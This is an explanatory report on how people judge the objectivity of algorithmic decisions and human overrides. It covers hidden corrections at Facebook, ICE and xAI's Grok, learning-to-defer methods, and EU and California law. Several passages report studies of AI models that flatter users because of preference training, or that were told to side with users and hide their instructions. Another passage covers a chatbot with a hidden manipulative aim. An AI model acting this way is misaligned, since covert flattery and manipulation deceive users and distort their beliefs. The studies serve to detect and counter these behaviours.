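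In the second study, 164 women imagined applying for their dream job. Of these, 46% chose the algorithm over a man and 25% chose it over a woman. In the original sample, the figures among participants who passed all the checks were 44% and 31%, a difference that could well have been due to chance. The researchers then recruited 200 more people. They disclose this, but adding participants after seeing a disappointing result makes a false finding more likely.

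The researchers asked the women to choose whoever would give them the best chance, so these choices don't show what the women thought about objectivity. A woman might choose a female evaluator because she expects impartial treatment, or because she hopes for some favouritism.

The third study measured objectivity directly. In it, 288 women imagined applying for a new position within their company, then rated on 11-point scales how logical, rational and objective the algorithm and the human resources manager would be. They rated the algorithm 0.60 points more objective than a male manager and 0.27 points less objective than a female one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

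Similarly, the 311 men in the third study rated the algorithm 0.35 points more objective than a female manager and 0.34 points less objective than a male one, with about the same uncertainty. Men and women may therefore each suspect bias from the other sex, although the manager's sex had a clearer effect on women's choices than on men's. Even so, only a third of all participants in the second study chose the algorithm, and participants in the third still leaned towards the human on average.

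A company can't conclude from these studies that letting a man overrule its algorithm will make the final decision look less objective to women, because the women chose between an algorithm alone and a human alone. It is a reasonable guess, but the police story gives some reason to doubt it. Adding an officer who always analysed the case raised perceived fairness from 4.50 to 5.02, although people found the officer alone no fairer than the algorithm. Perhaps they thought that the officer and the algorithm would keep each other in check. The officer may also have made the procedure seem fairer but less objective, and finding out would require measuring both.

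People who turn to an algorithm to avoid bias may not escape it. Pethig and Kroenung took the questions for their first study from a tool that Austria's employment service had developed to predict who would find work. That tool predicted lower chances for women than for men with the same characteristics, so a woman who chose it to avoid a prejudiced man could still have been rated lower because of her sex.

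### Differences between decision subjects

Molina and Sundar found that people who distrust other people tend to trust AI moderation more. Sundar's explanation is that these people see machines as accurate, objective and free from ideological bias. Learning that a human moderator checks the AI's decisions could therefore remove their main reason for trusting those decisions.

Conservatives were also more likely to trust AI moderators, which the researchers attributed to distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. Experienced technology users trusted AI moderators less because they thought machines would miss the nuances of language. These are correlations, so another difference between the groups might explain them. They also concern trust, and a conservative who trusts an AI moderator may still think its decisions about his own posts are unfair.

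A person's demographic group is a poor guide to what they will think of an algorithm. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, Black participants rated the algorithm alone as more accurate than others did (5.34 against 4.68), but they also gave higher accuracy ratings across all four procedures together (5.65 against 4.75). Their ratings therefore aren't a sign of a special preference for algorithms, although such a preference might be expected because Black Americans have often faced discrimination from officials. Women gave lower fairness ratings than men, largely because they expected less accuracy, and older people gave slightly lower ratings than younger ones.

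### Imagined decisions and real ones

Almost all of these results come from people who read a short scenario on a screen and had nothing at stake. Even the unemployed women in the first choice study stood to lose only a 50-cent bonus, which the researchers paid to everyone without evaluating anyone.

People subject to real decisions also learn the outcome, which can affect perceived fairness more than the procedure does. In an experiment from *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers randomly told people that an algorithm had passed or failed them. Those told they had failed rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale, nearly twice the difference between the best and worst procedures in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in many ways, but a thorough review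 is unlikely to reassure a defendant much if he has just lost his freedom.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach defend their use of imagined scenarios by citing research in which such scenarios predicted real behaviour remarkably well. But participants in that research were encouraged to compare different options, whereas each of their own participants read about only one procedure. Comparing options can change people's preferences. Yurrita and colleagues describe a study in which people preferred a human with an algorithm for complex tasks only when they could compare that arrangement with another. A real applicant usually sees only one arrangement, so the benefit of adding a human may be smaller in practice than a side-by-side comparison suggests.

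In a slightly more realistic experiment, reported in Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, participants logged in at least twice a day for two days and saw a harassing comment that a human, an AI or an unknown moderator had dealt with. They trusted all three about equally when the harassment was obvious, but when it was unclear whether the comment was harassment, they had more doubts about the AI's decision and about whether anyone was accountable for it. This fits Lee's finding that people doubt machines most when a task calls for judgment. But the participants were bystanders to an exchange between two bots, and someone whose own comment had been removed might have reacted differently.

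The scenarios also told people exactly what the human did, such as analysing every case before deciding. A real applicant may get only a letter with an official's name on it, and have no way of knowing whether that official changed the AI's answer or even read the file.

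## Corrections that are hidden or unexplained

An undisclosed correction is a human change to an AI's output that the people who rely on the output, or are judged by it, don't know about. An applicant who receives only a decision letter can't tell whether someone changed the output, or whether someone had already changed the model's rules so that it would reject people like her.

Organisations often defend an automated decision with evidence about the model, such as an accuracy study or a bias audit. That evidence covers the final decision only if nobody has changed the model's answer, or if somebody has checked the changes too. A lender could truthfully publish a clean audit of its model while the reviewers who correct the model's decisions treated two groups of customers differently.

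### A fair model with unequal results

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and the model approves 50% in each. Reviewers then check the refusals and reverse 10% of them in group A and 2% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 500 | 500 |
| Model refuses | 500 | 500 |
| Refusals that reviewers reverse | 50 | 10 |
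| Final approvals | 550 (55%) | 510 (51%) |

An audit of the model would find no gap, yet the lender approves 55% of one group and 51% of the other. If the model approves a share *m* of each group, and reviewers reverse shares *r*A and *r*B of the refusals, the final gap is

(1 − *m*)(*r*A − *r*B)

Here the gap is 0.5 × 0.08, or 4 percentage points. If a stricter model approved only 20% of each group, the same reviewers would create a gap of 6.4 points. A lender that tightens its model therefore gives its reviewers more influence, even if they don't change their habits.

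The reviewers changed only 60 of the 2,000 decisions, so the lender could say that its staff accept the model's answer 97% of the time. An outsider with only the final decisions would struggle to prove unequal treatment, because even if the lender treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap of at least 4 points in samples of this size about 7% of the time. But anyone with the reviewers' records could see that they reversed 50 of 500 refusals in one group and 10 of 500 in the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

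A list of the overrides alone wouldn't show the problem as clearly. It would include the 60 applicants whose refusals reviewers reversed, but omit the 40 or so in group B who lost out because reviewers didn't reverse refusals at group A's rate. To see the difference in treatment, readers would have to compare the reversals with the number of refusals in each group.

The reviewers may have had a good reason, for example if the model misread payslips more often in group A, or they may have favoured people like themselves. By hiding the reversals, the lender prevents its reviewers from defending good ones and its customers from challenging bad ones.

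There is experimental evidence that reviewers bring their own preferences to decisions when a fairer model advises them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and others had a "fair" AI that didn't. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

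Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either AI, but they followed both only weakly, and they followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Without AI, they favoured women on average. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias towards men with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Professionals' stated preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about as much with the fair AI as without any AI. An auditor could have correctly reported that the fair AI ignored both characteristics, even though an applicant's chances still depended partly on which professional was choosing.

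### Where people can hide a correction

People can hide a correction in a single decision, in the rules or thresholds that a system applies to everybody, or in a model's instructions or training. A hidden override affects one case, while a hidden rule change can affect every later case, including those handled by reviewers who don't know about it. Changes to instructions or training are even harder to recognise, because the altered answers look like the model's own.

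Facebook's Trending Topics, a list of popular news subjects shown to users, is an example of hidden changes to individual decisions. In May 2016, former contractors told Gizmodo that people working on the list had left out stories of interest to conservatives and added others that weren't popular enough to qualify. Facebook had presented the list as showing what was popular on the site, so users had little reason to suspect that editors were choosing topics.

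Readers couldn't tell from the list whether the accusation was true, because a missing story might have been removed by an editor or might never have become popular. Facebook investigated and said it had found no evidence of systematic bias, though it couldn't rule out isolated improper actions. In August 2016 it replaced the editors with a more automated process. This addressed the suspicion about the editors' politics, but within days the list featured a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly, an error the editors might have caught.

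### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

In the United States, immigration officials changed the rules of the risk assessment tool itself. Since 2012, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain while their immigration cases continue. According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021), the tool combines database records with an interview and rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It originally recommended release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor. An ICE supervisor then made the final decision in every case.

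The government introduced the tool partly to reduce detention. But according to Koulish and Evans, ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in 2017. After that, the tool could still rate someone as low risk on both scales but could no longer recommend their release.

The 2017 change became public the following year. Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* quotes ICE as saying it made the change to bring its processes into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement. This was a policy reason, and ICE offered no evidence that low-risk people had become more dangerous. Quartz reported that the tool now always recommended detention, which slightly overstates the change, since the tool could still pass a case to a supervisor.

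An ICE spokesman confirmed that release was no longer an option but said the tool could still make recommendations about bond, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. That conflicts with Koulish and Evans's account. The records seem to support their account, because a separate analysis of ICE's data also dates the end of bond recommendations to around 2015.

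Outsiders had no easy way to check. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) say they were the first to obtain the algorithm and publish how it worked, eight years after ICE started using it.

Officials still made every final decision, but removing the tool's release recommendation cut releases by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Hausman (2025) used the suddenness of the change to estimate this effect in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who went against the tool and ordered a release.

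Hausman also found that before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Once the tool stopped recommending release, officers could detain low-risk people without overriding it.

The officers may have helped bring about such changes. *The Human Factor* (Koulish, 2019) studied 1.4 million detention cases from 2012 to 2016 and concluded that officers' preferences explained changes to the tool in those years. If an organisation changes its rules to match what its reviewers keep doing, their decisions are no longer recorded as overrides, even though their preferences still affect the results.

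### How the numbers came out in court

In 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union sued ICE for records about the tool, including documents about any changes since January 2016 (*New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*). Two years later, the data the group obtained became the main evidence in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action against ICE's New York office. In that case, Judge Hellerstein (2020) described what had happened to people whom the tool rated as low risk for both flight and danger.

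| Outcome in New York | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

The plaintiffs alleged that ICE's New York office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. ICE denied this and said that officers considered each person individually and were departing from the tool's recommendations more often than before.

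Hellerstein replied that this didn't explain why releases had collapsed. ICE also argued that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or charges, but it didn't claim that that share had changed markedly around 2017. He wrote that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

In a preliminary ruling, he found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, and ordered the New York office not to apply stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

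The altered software can't explain the whole fall in releases in New York. Hausman found that the change roughly halved releases overall, but in New York they fell from about 16% of all cases to under 2%. The plaintiffs attributed the steeper fall to a policy that the local office had adopted on its own at about the same time. Even with years of data, it was hard to separate the effect of officials' changes to the tool from the effect of their decisions in individual cases.

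When ICE arrested Jose Velesaca, for whom the case is named, it gave him a notice saying that it wouldn't set bond and that he could ask an immigration judge to review the decision. He had two drunk-driving convictions, and the judge later refused him bond because of them. ICE might well have detained him under the old rules too. He could hardly have known from the notice whether ICE detained him because of his record, an officer's general reluctance to release people or the missing option in the software.

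Exposure didn't end the practice quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Velesaca v. Decker*, reports that ICE tried and failed to have the order modified, and that the plaintiffs moved to enforce it in December 2020. A 2022 settlement requires officers to document their assessment of each person and gives the plaintiffs' lawyers regular reports, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

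The Bronx Defenders represent the plaintiffs, so their account gives one side of the case. In March 2025, the lawyers went back to court and said the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). A judge later ordered ICE to comply and extended the monitoring by one day for each day it failed to. The lawyers couldn't use the reports to make officers release anyone, but they could see in them, within a few years, what they had needed a lawsuit to discover the first time.

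### Changes to a chatbot's instructions

A chatbot's answers depend partly on its system prompt, instructions that the company adds to every conversation and that users don't normally see. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

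In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation and in breach of company policies. The company began publishing Grok's prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

Both changes became public because users noticed something odd, the instruction itself in the first case and irrelevant answers in the second. A change that affected only answers on the relevant subject would have been much harder to spot. For example, a user who asked about misinformation and got a reply that left out every source critical of Musk would have had no obvious reason to think anything was missing.

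Publishing a prompt also doesn't reveal what people have changed through training. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, point out that companies that train models on people's preferences can accidentally reward the models for agreeing with the user. In that case no one wrote an instruction to flatter, so an outsider would have to test the model's answers to find the tendency.

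### What people do when they are told

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested what happens when people learn that a chatbot tends to take their side. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and not to disclose its instructions. One group saw no label during the conversation. The others saw one of three banners, which said that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and this could harm their relationships and well-being.

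The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings about agreement slightly lowered participants' ratings of how objective the chatbot's answers seemed (*d* = −0.11). Cohen's *d*, like the Hedges' *g* used earlier, expresses a difference in standard deviations, so if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the drop would be about a sixth of a point. This effect was detectable but smaller than 0.15, which the researchers had set before the experiment as the smallest effect they would consider interesting.

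The warnings also reduced trust, but they didn't reliably make participants less sure they had been in the right or more willing to repair the conflict. The results don't rule out a small benefit. Still, a company that added such a label could claim to have been open about the problem while its chatbot went on influencing people almost as much as before.

Smith and colleagues got a much larger effect by explaining the influence as it happened. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some, the interface marked manipulative passages, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. The beliefs of people who saw these explanations moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without this help. They also considered the advice more biased and the chatbot less reliable.

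The two experiments can't show that explanations work better than labels, because the chatbots had different aims and the researchers measured different outcomes. But a specific explanation gives people something to check, so they don't have to guess which answers a general warning applies to. In early interviews, one user told Smith and colleagues that the chatbot had seemed to be pushing, "but I didn't know how". The researchers also dropped a panel that listed every tactic, because users in those interviews found it overwhelming and rarely opened it.

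Detailed disclosure can also reduce trust in an organisation, even when it mentions human checks. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. The articles came with either no disclosure, one line about the use of AI, or a paragraph that described what the AI had done and said that human journalists had reviewed the article. Readers then rated how fair, unbiased and accurate the articles and the news outlet were, which is close to perceived objectivity.

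Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, and it also made people less willing to subscribe, yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it. Participants checked an article's source more often with the one-line disclosure than with none, and most often with the detailed one. A short notice may therefore make readers more careful without lowering the trust they report, though a study of 40 participants could easily have missed a small drop.

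These results concern disclosures about AI and may not apply to disclosures about people. A reader who learns that software wrote an article may worry about errors, while a borrower who learns that a loan officer changed the model's answer may worry about favouritism. None of the three experiments compares a hidden override with one that is disclosed, or with one that is both disclosed and explained. The argument that hidden corrections damage perceived objectivity therefore rests on cases such as ICE's and on indirect evidence. A direct test would show people the same decision and randomly vary whether they were told about the override and the reason for it.

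### When lower trust is the right response

The chatbot in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues was biased towards the user, so participants who rated it as less objective after a warning were closer to the truth. If anything, their ratings fell too little. These results are therefore a poor reason for an organisation to withhold such warnings.

Customers also lack a relevant fact if they trust the lender because they believe that its model treats both groups alike and that nobody changes the result. The machine heuristic makes this mistake more likely, since people who know a computer was involved may assume that the rule was consistent. If the lender discloses that reviewers reverse refusals five times as often in one group as in the other, customers' trust should fall until the lender can justify the difference.

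Lower trust isn't always justified. Prajod and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The label made readers more suspicious but no better at judging accuracy. A lender that told customers only that "staff may adjust some decisions" could have the same effect, because customers couldn't tell which decisions to doubt.

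A correction discovered later may damage trust more than one the organisation disclosed at the start. If a newspaper discovers the lender's 60 reversals and the lender has kept no records, customers have reason to doubt all 2,000 decisions, including the 1,940 the reviewers left unchanged. If the lender had recorded each change and the reason for it, it could at least limit the dispute to the cases its reviewers changed and the refusals they might have reversed.

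## Keeping human control at a lower cost in accuracy

The lender in the last example could have its reviewers check only the applications the model is unsure about, rather than every refusal, and let the model decide the rest. Content moderators already work this way. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how Facebook and other platforms let an algorithm filter out posts that obviously break the rules and give the remainder to human moderators.

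### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

This selective review can reduce errors because it keeps reviewers away from answers they are more likely to make wrong than to correct. In an invented example, an AI handles 10,000 cases and is right in 98% of the 8,000 easier ones and 83% of the 2,000 harder ones. The reviewer corrects 40% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

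| | AI's errors | Errors the reviewer fixes | Errors the reviewer introduces | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 easier cases | 160 | 64 | 392 | 488 |
| 2,000 harder cases | 340 | 136 | 83 | 287 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 475 | 775 |

There are 500 errors with no review, 775 if the reviewer checks everything, and 447 if the reviewer checks only the harder cases. The 447 include the 287 in the table and 160 among the easier cases, which nobody checks. Selective review also takes a fifth of the reviewer's time.

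The accuracy condition from earlier shows where to draw the line. If *p* is the chance that the AI's answer is right, reviewing the case reduces errors on average only if

*p* < *c* / (*c* + *f*)

If a reviewer catches 40% of the model's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions, the threshold is about 89%. The lender should send the reviewer the applications where the model's chance of being right is below that, and let the model's decision stand on the rest. For a reviewer who catches the same share of errors but wrongly overrides only 1% of correct decisions, the threshold rises to about 98%.

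The example assumes that the reviewer is equally good at both kinds of cases. Cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too, and if the false-override rate on the harder cases rose above about 8%, reviewing them would also lower accuracy. But a reviewer who finds a mistake in one case out of six may stay more alert than one who finds a mistake in one out of twenty.

People who check AI output seem to prefer selective review. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Many went through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline grades. The workshops explored how the work felt, so they don't show that the experts would have caught more errors with selective review.

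### When the AI's confidence is misleading

Selective review works only if the AI is less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 2,000 cases it sends to the reviewer are effectively random and will contain about 100 of the 500 errors. The reviewer fixes 40 of those and introduces 95 new ones, which leaves 555 errors, compared with 500 without review. If the AI is wrongly confident about the harder cases and sends 2,000 easier ones instead, 582 errors remain.

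Selective review can still reduce errors when the AI's confidence is an imperfect guide to its mistakes. With this reviewer, it does so as long as the 2,000 reviewed cases contain at least 223 of the 500 mistakes. In the original example, they contain 340.

An AI can be overconfident and still rank its answers correctly from least to most likely to be right. If it reports 99% confidence in the harder cases and 99.9% in the easier ones, a rule that sends reviewers every case below 89% will send them none. The lender can fix this by setting the threshold according to how often the model was right at each confidence level in the past, or by sending reviewers the least confident fifth of cases.

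An AI that is most confident where it is wrong is much harder to deal with. A hospital might buy a new scanner whose images the AI misreads with no drop in confidence. No confidence threshold would pick out those images, so reviewers would see them only if someone also checked confident answers.

### Training a model to defer

A confidence threshold also doesn't measure whether the human would do better. An AI might be 80% sure about each of two scans. One shows a faint mark that the radiologist would judge correctly only 60% of the time. The other shows an old implant, which she would recognise 95% of the time. A threshold treats the two scans alike, though only the second should go to her.

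Learning to defer is a way of training a model to make this distinction. The older approach, which researchers have studied since at least 1970, gives every handover the same penalty. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. In learning to defer, the penalty for a handover depends on how likely the human is to get that case wrong.

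The training examples each contain a case *x*, the right answer *y* and the answer *m* that a human gave. The system learns two things from them: an answer *h*(*x*), and a choice *r*(*x*), which is 0 if the AI keeps the case and 1 if it passes the case on. The aim is to make this average as small as possible:

average of [(1 − *r*(*x*)) × (1 if *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*, otherwise 0) + *r*(*x*) × (1 if *m* ≠ *y*, otherwise 0)]

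The first part counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the human's errors on the rest. Developers can also add a charge for the human's time. Without one, the best rule is to pass a case on when

P(human is right | *x*) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right | *x*)

This count of errors is difficult to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as one more possible answer. A model that sorts X-rays into five diagnoses would get a sixth option. For each training case, the model pays a penalty of

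−log(score for the right answer) − (1 if the human was right, otherwise 0) × log(score for "defer")

The scores are positive and add up to 1. The model can lower its penalty by giving a higher score to the right answer or, only if the human was right, to "defer". Mozannar and Sontag prove that the model with the lowest possible average penalty makes the same choices as the best rule, although a real model with limited data may not reach that minimum.

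Training the two parts together can also change what the AI learns. In one illustration, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the AI is too simple to learn both groups. If the AI is trained alone, it does badly on both, whereas training that accounts for the expert can let it specialize in the smaller group. The pair is then more accurate, but the AI would be a poor substitute when the expert is unavailable.

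The evidence for such systems comes mostly from simulations. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used picture labels from real people to build three artificial experts, each knowledgeable about different kinds of picture. It compared its learned rule with a simple one that left a picture to the AI if the AI was at least 50% confident and otherwise chose an expert at random. The learned rule sent pictures to experts who were substantially more accurate on them.

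Real experts' performance also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A model trained on the early readings would keep passing cases to radiologists after they had become worse at reading them.

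Mou and colleagues therefore let the model take account of whether the expert's recent answers were right. In tests on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this was more accurate than the standard method. However, the experts in these tests were simulated. In practice, a hospital may not learn for months whether a reading was correct, and the model gets this feedback only on the cases it passes to the expert.

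Handing a case to either the human or the AI has a more basic limit, which *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates with a task in which each sees a different clue. For example, one clue might narrow four possible diagnoses to two, and the other to a different pair that shares only one diagnosis with the first. Whoever gets the case has to guess between two diagnoses, although the clues together give the answer. A reviewer who sees the AI's output before deciding can combine the clues, but may also defer to the AI when it is wrong.

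### A judgment made before seeing the AI's

Asking reviewers for their own answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article from the innovation lab of France's data protection authority, reviews the evidence for this and other arrangements.

Barot describes a study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, sometimes with an AI's recommendation. The clinicians did about equally well with and without the AI, and worse than the AI alone. When the recommendation was wrong, they did worse than clinicians who hadn't received one. In another study, doctors made better diagnoses with good advice and worse ones with bad advice, whether the researchers labelled it as coming from a person or an AI. She suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they hadn't yet formed their own view, rather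 than because they trusted machines.

If she is right, judging first should protect reviewers from an AI's mistakes, though, as described earlier, it also makes them less willing to accept its better answers. So judging first suits cases where the AI is no more accurate than its reviewers or where the AI's confidence is low.

Barot also describes an arrangement in which the human and the AI answer separately and a third party settles any disagreement. Ideally, the third party wouldn't know which answer came from the AI, and so couldn't favour or reject it for that reason. The extra work is manageable because the third party sees only the disputes, which were 38 cases out of 100 in the earlier example of a judge and an AI with independent mistakes. Barot bases the recommendation on research into bias and doesn't cite a trial of the arrangement.

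### Who may override, and on what record

An organisation can also limit overrides to people who have shown that they make good ones. Among the bail judges, past results predicted later results much better than experience did. But reviewers can be compared fairly only on similar cases. The hypothetical reviewer above is right in 62% of overrides on the harder cases and only 14% on the easier ones. If two equally skilled reviewers received different kinds of case, the organisation might allow only one of them to override.

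Judging a reviewer also takes many overrides. A reviewer who is right in 12 out of 20 could easily have a true success rate between about 40% and 80%, so nobody could tell whether the overrides help. With 219 overrides, the number the invented reviewer makes on the harder cases, the range narrows to about 56% to 68%. A small office may have to pool its reviewers' results or set limits by type of case. The retailer from earlier could have let merchants override its tool for new products but not for products with a long sales history.

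All of this requires a log of the AI's original answer, the final decision, and who changed the answer, when and why. Recorded reasons can also improve the system. If ten judges each note that a defendant missed a hearing because he was in hospital, the court can start asking about hospital stays before it calculates the score.

Requiring a reason for every override makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing with it. Barot notes that reviewers under time pressure tend to follow the algorithm, and that overriding it can feel risky if people would otherwise blame the algorithm for a mistake. A required reason might therefore discourage good overrides as well as careless ones. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements would reduce the difference in effort.

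Full review lowers accuracy only through bad overrides, so an organisation that must have a person check every case can still reduce the loss by requiring a second signature on each override. Suppose the reviewer in the example still checks all 10,000 cases, but this rule cuts the false-override rate from 5% to 1% and the catch rate from 40% to 30%. The reviewer now fixes 150 errors and introduces 95, which leaves 445, almost the same as with selective review. These rates are invented, and a second signature could just as well become a formality.

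### Checking the decisions nobody changed

An override log can't show what share of the AI's mistakes the reviewer caught, because the missed mistakes are in the decisions that nobody changed. In the example, the reviewer fixes 136 errors in the harder cases and misses 204 among the 1,781 answers they accept. A thorough check of 300 of those accepted answers, chosen at random, would find about 34 errors. From this, the organisation could estimate that the reviewer missed about 200 errors and caught about 40% of the total.

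The answers that no reviewer saw need to be checked with a separate random sample. If the AI is right in 98% of these easier cases, a sample of 200 will contain about 4 errors. If its accuracy falls to 95%, the sample will contain about 10.

The checks have to be better than ordinary review to show such a change. The hypothetical reviewer would override about 11 of the 200 answers before the fall and about 13 or 14 after it. The difference is small because most of those overrides are the reviewer's own mistakes. A useful check might use two experts, a later test result, or more time.

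Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example of how to divide this work. A radiologist corrects individual scans as they come in, a senior radiologist audits a record of the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the AI's performance over time. The officer might never override a diagnosis but could have the system retrained, which would prevent mistakes in thousands of later scans.

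The people a decision is about can find errors too, if they know that an AI was involved and which facts it used. If a scheduling app records a worker's approved leave as absence, she may be the only person who would recognize the mistake. A notice that says only "we use automated tools" doesn't tell her what the app recorded, so she can't correct it.

### What the law requires

Human oversight is partly a legal duty, so organisations can't choose among these arrangements on accuracy alone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Barot, the overseer must be able to detect errors, override the system's output or interrupt the system, and must be aware of the risk of trusting it too much. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so it leaves open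 how to show that oversight is effective.

The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those systems include ones used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The general date on which the Act began to apply did not change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

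Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

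Article 22 can apply even when an employee signs the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplied to banks. According to Barot, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision because bank employees, who formally decided on each loan, systematically relied on it.

This causes a problem for selective review, because if a lender lets its model decide 8,000 loan applications alone, those decisions are solely automated. Barot goes further and writes that a deferral algorithm doesn't meet the requirements of the GDPR and the AI Act unless it includes several layers of human intervention, because the choice of who decides is itself automated. Her article isn't a court ruling, and Article 22 allows some automated decisions. But a lender that relies on the exception for contracts would at least need staff who can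 properly reconsider a refusal when a customer asks.

California's new law gives employers less discretion over human review when they fire or discipline workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

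The employer must then give the worker a written notice. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The worker can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used. The worker with the misrecorded leave would have to make that request, since the notice needn't mention absences.

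The law is narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. California's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

An employer in California therefore can't use selective review to let a system fire people whenever its confidence is high. The employer could still use the system's confidence to decide which cases to investigate most thoroughly. The reviewer can stop a dismissal that the system recommends but has no duty to look for workers it should have flagged. This review may lower accuracy if reviewers block justified dismissals, but a worker who wrongly loses a job usually suffers more than an employer who keeps a poor worker for longer.

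The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might avoid both the corroboration and the notice by saying that a manager considered the score along with other things. The courts will probably have to decide how much a manager can rely on a score before the duties apply.

### Oversight as a loophole

Some critics think duties of this kind can do harm. One is the policy researcher Ben Green, whose 2022 paper on government algorithms is quoted in Wilson and colleagues' critique of "humanwashing". Green argues that oversight policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency can then adopt a flawed system, point to the official who reviews its output, and avoid responsibility for the harm. In his words, such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

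The immigration detention tool fits this description. ICE could say that officers considered each person individually, even though removing one option from the software had roughly halved releases.

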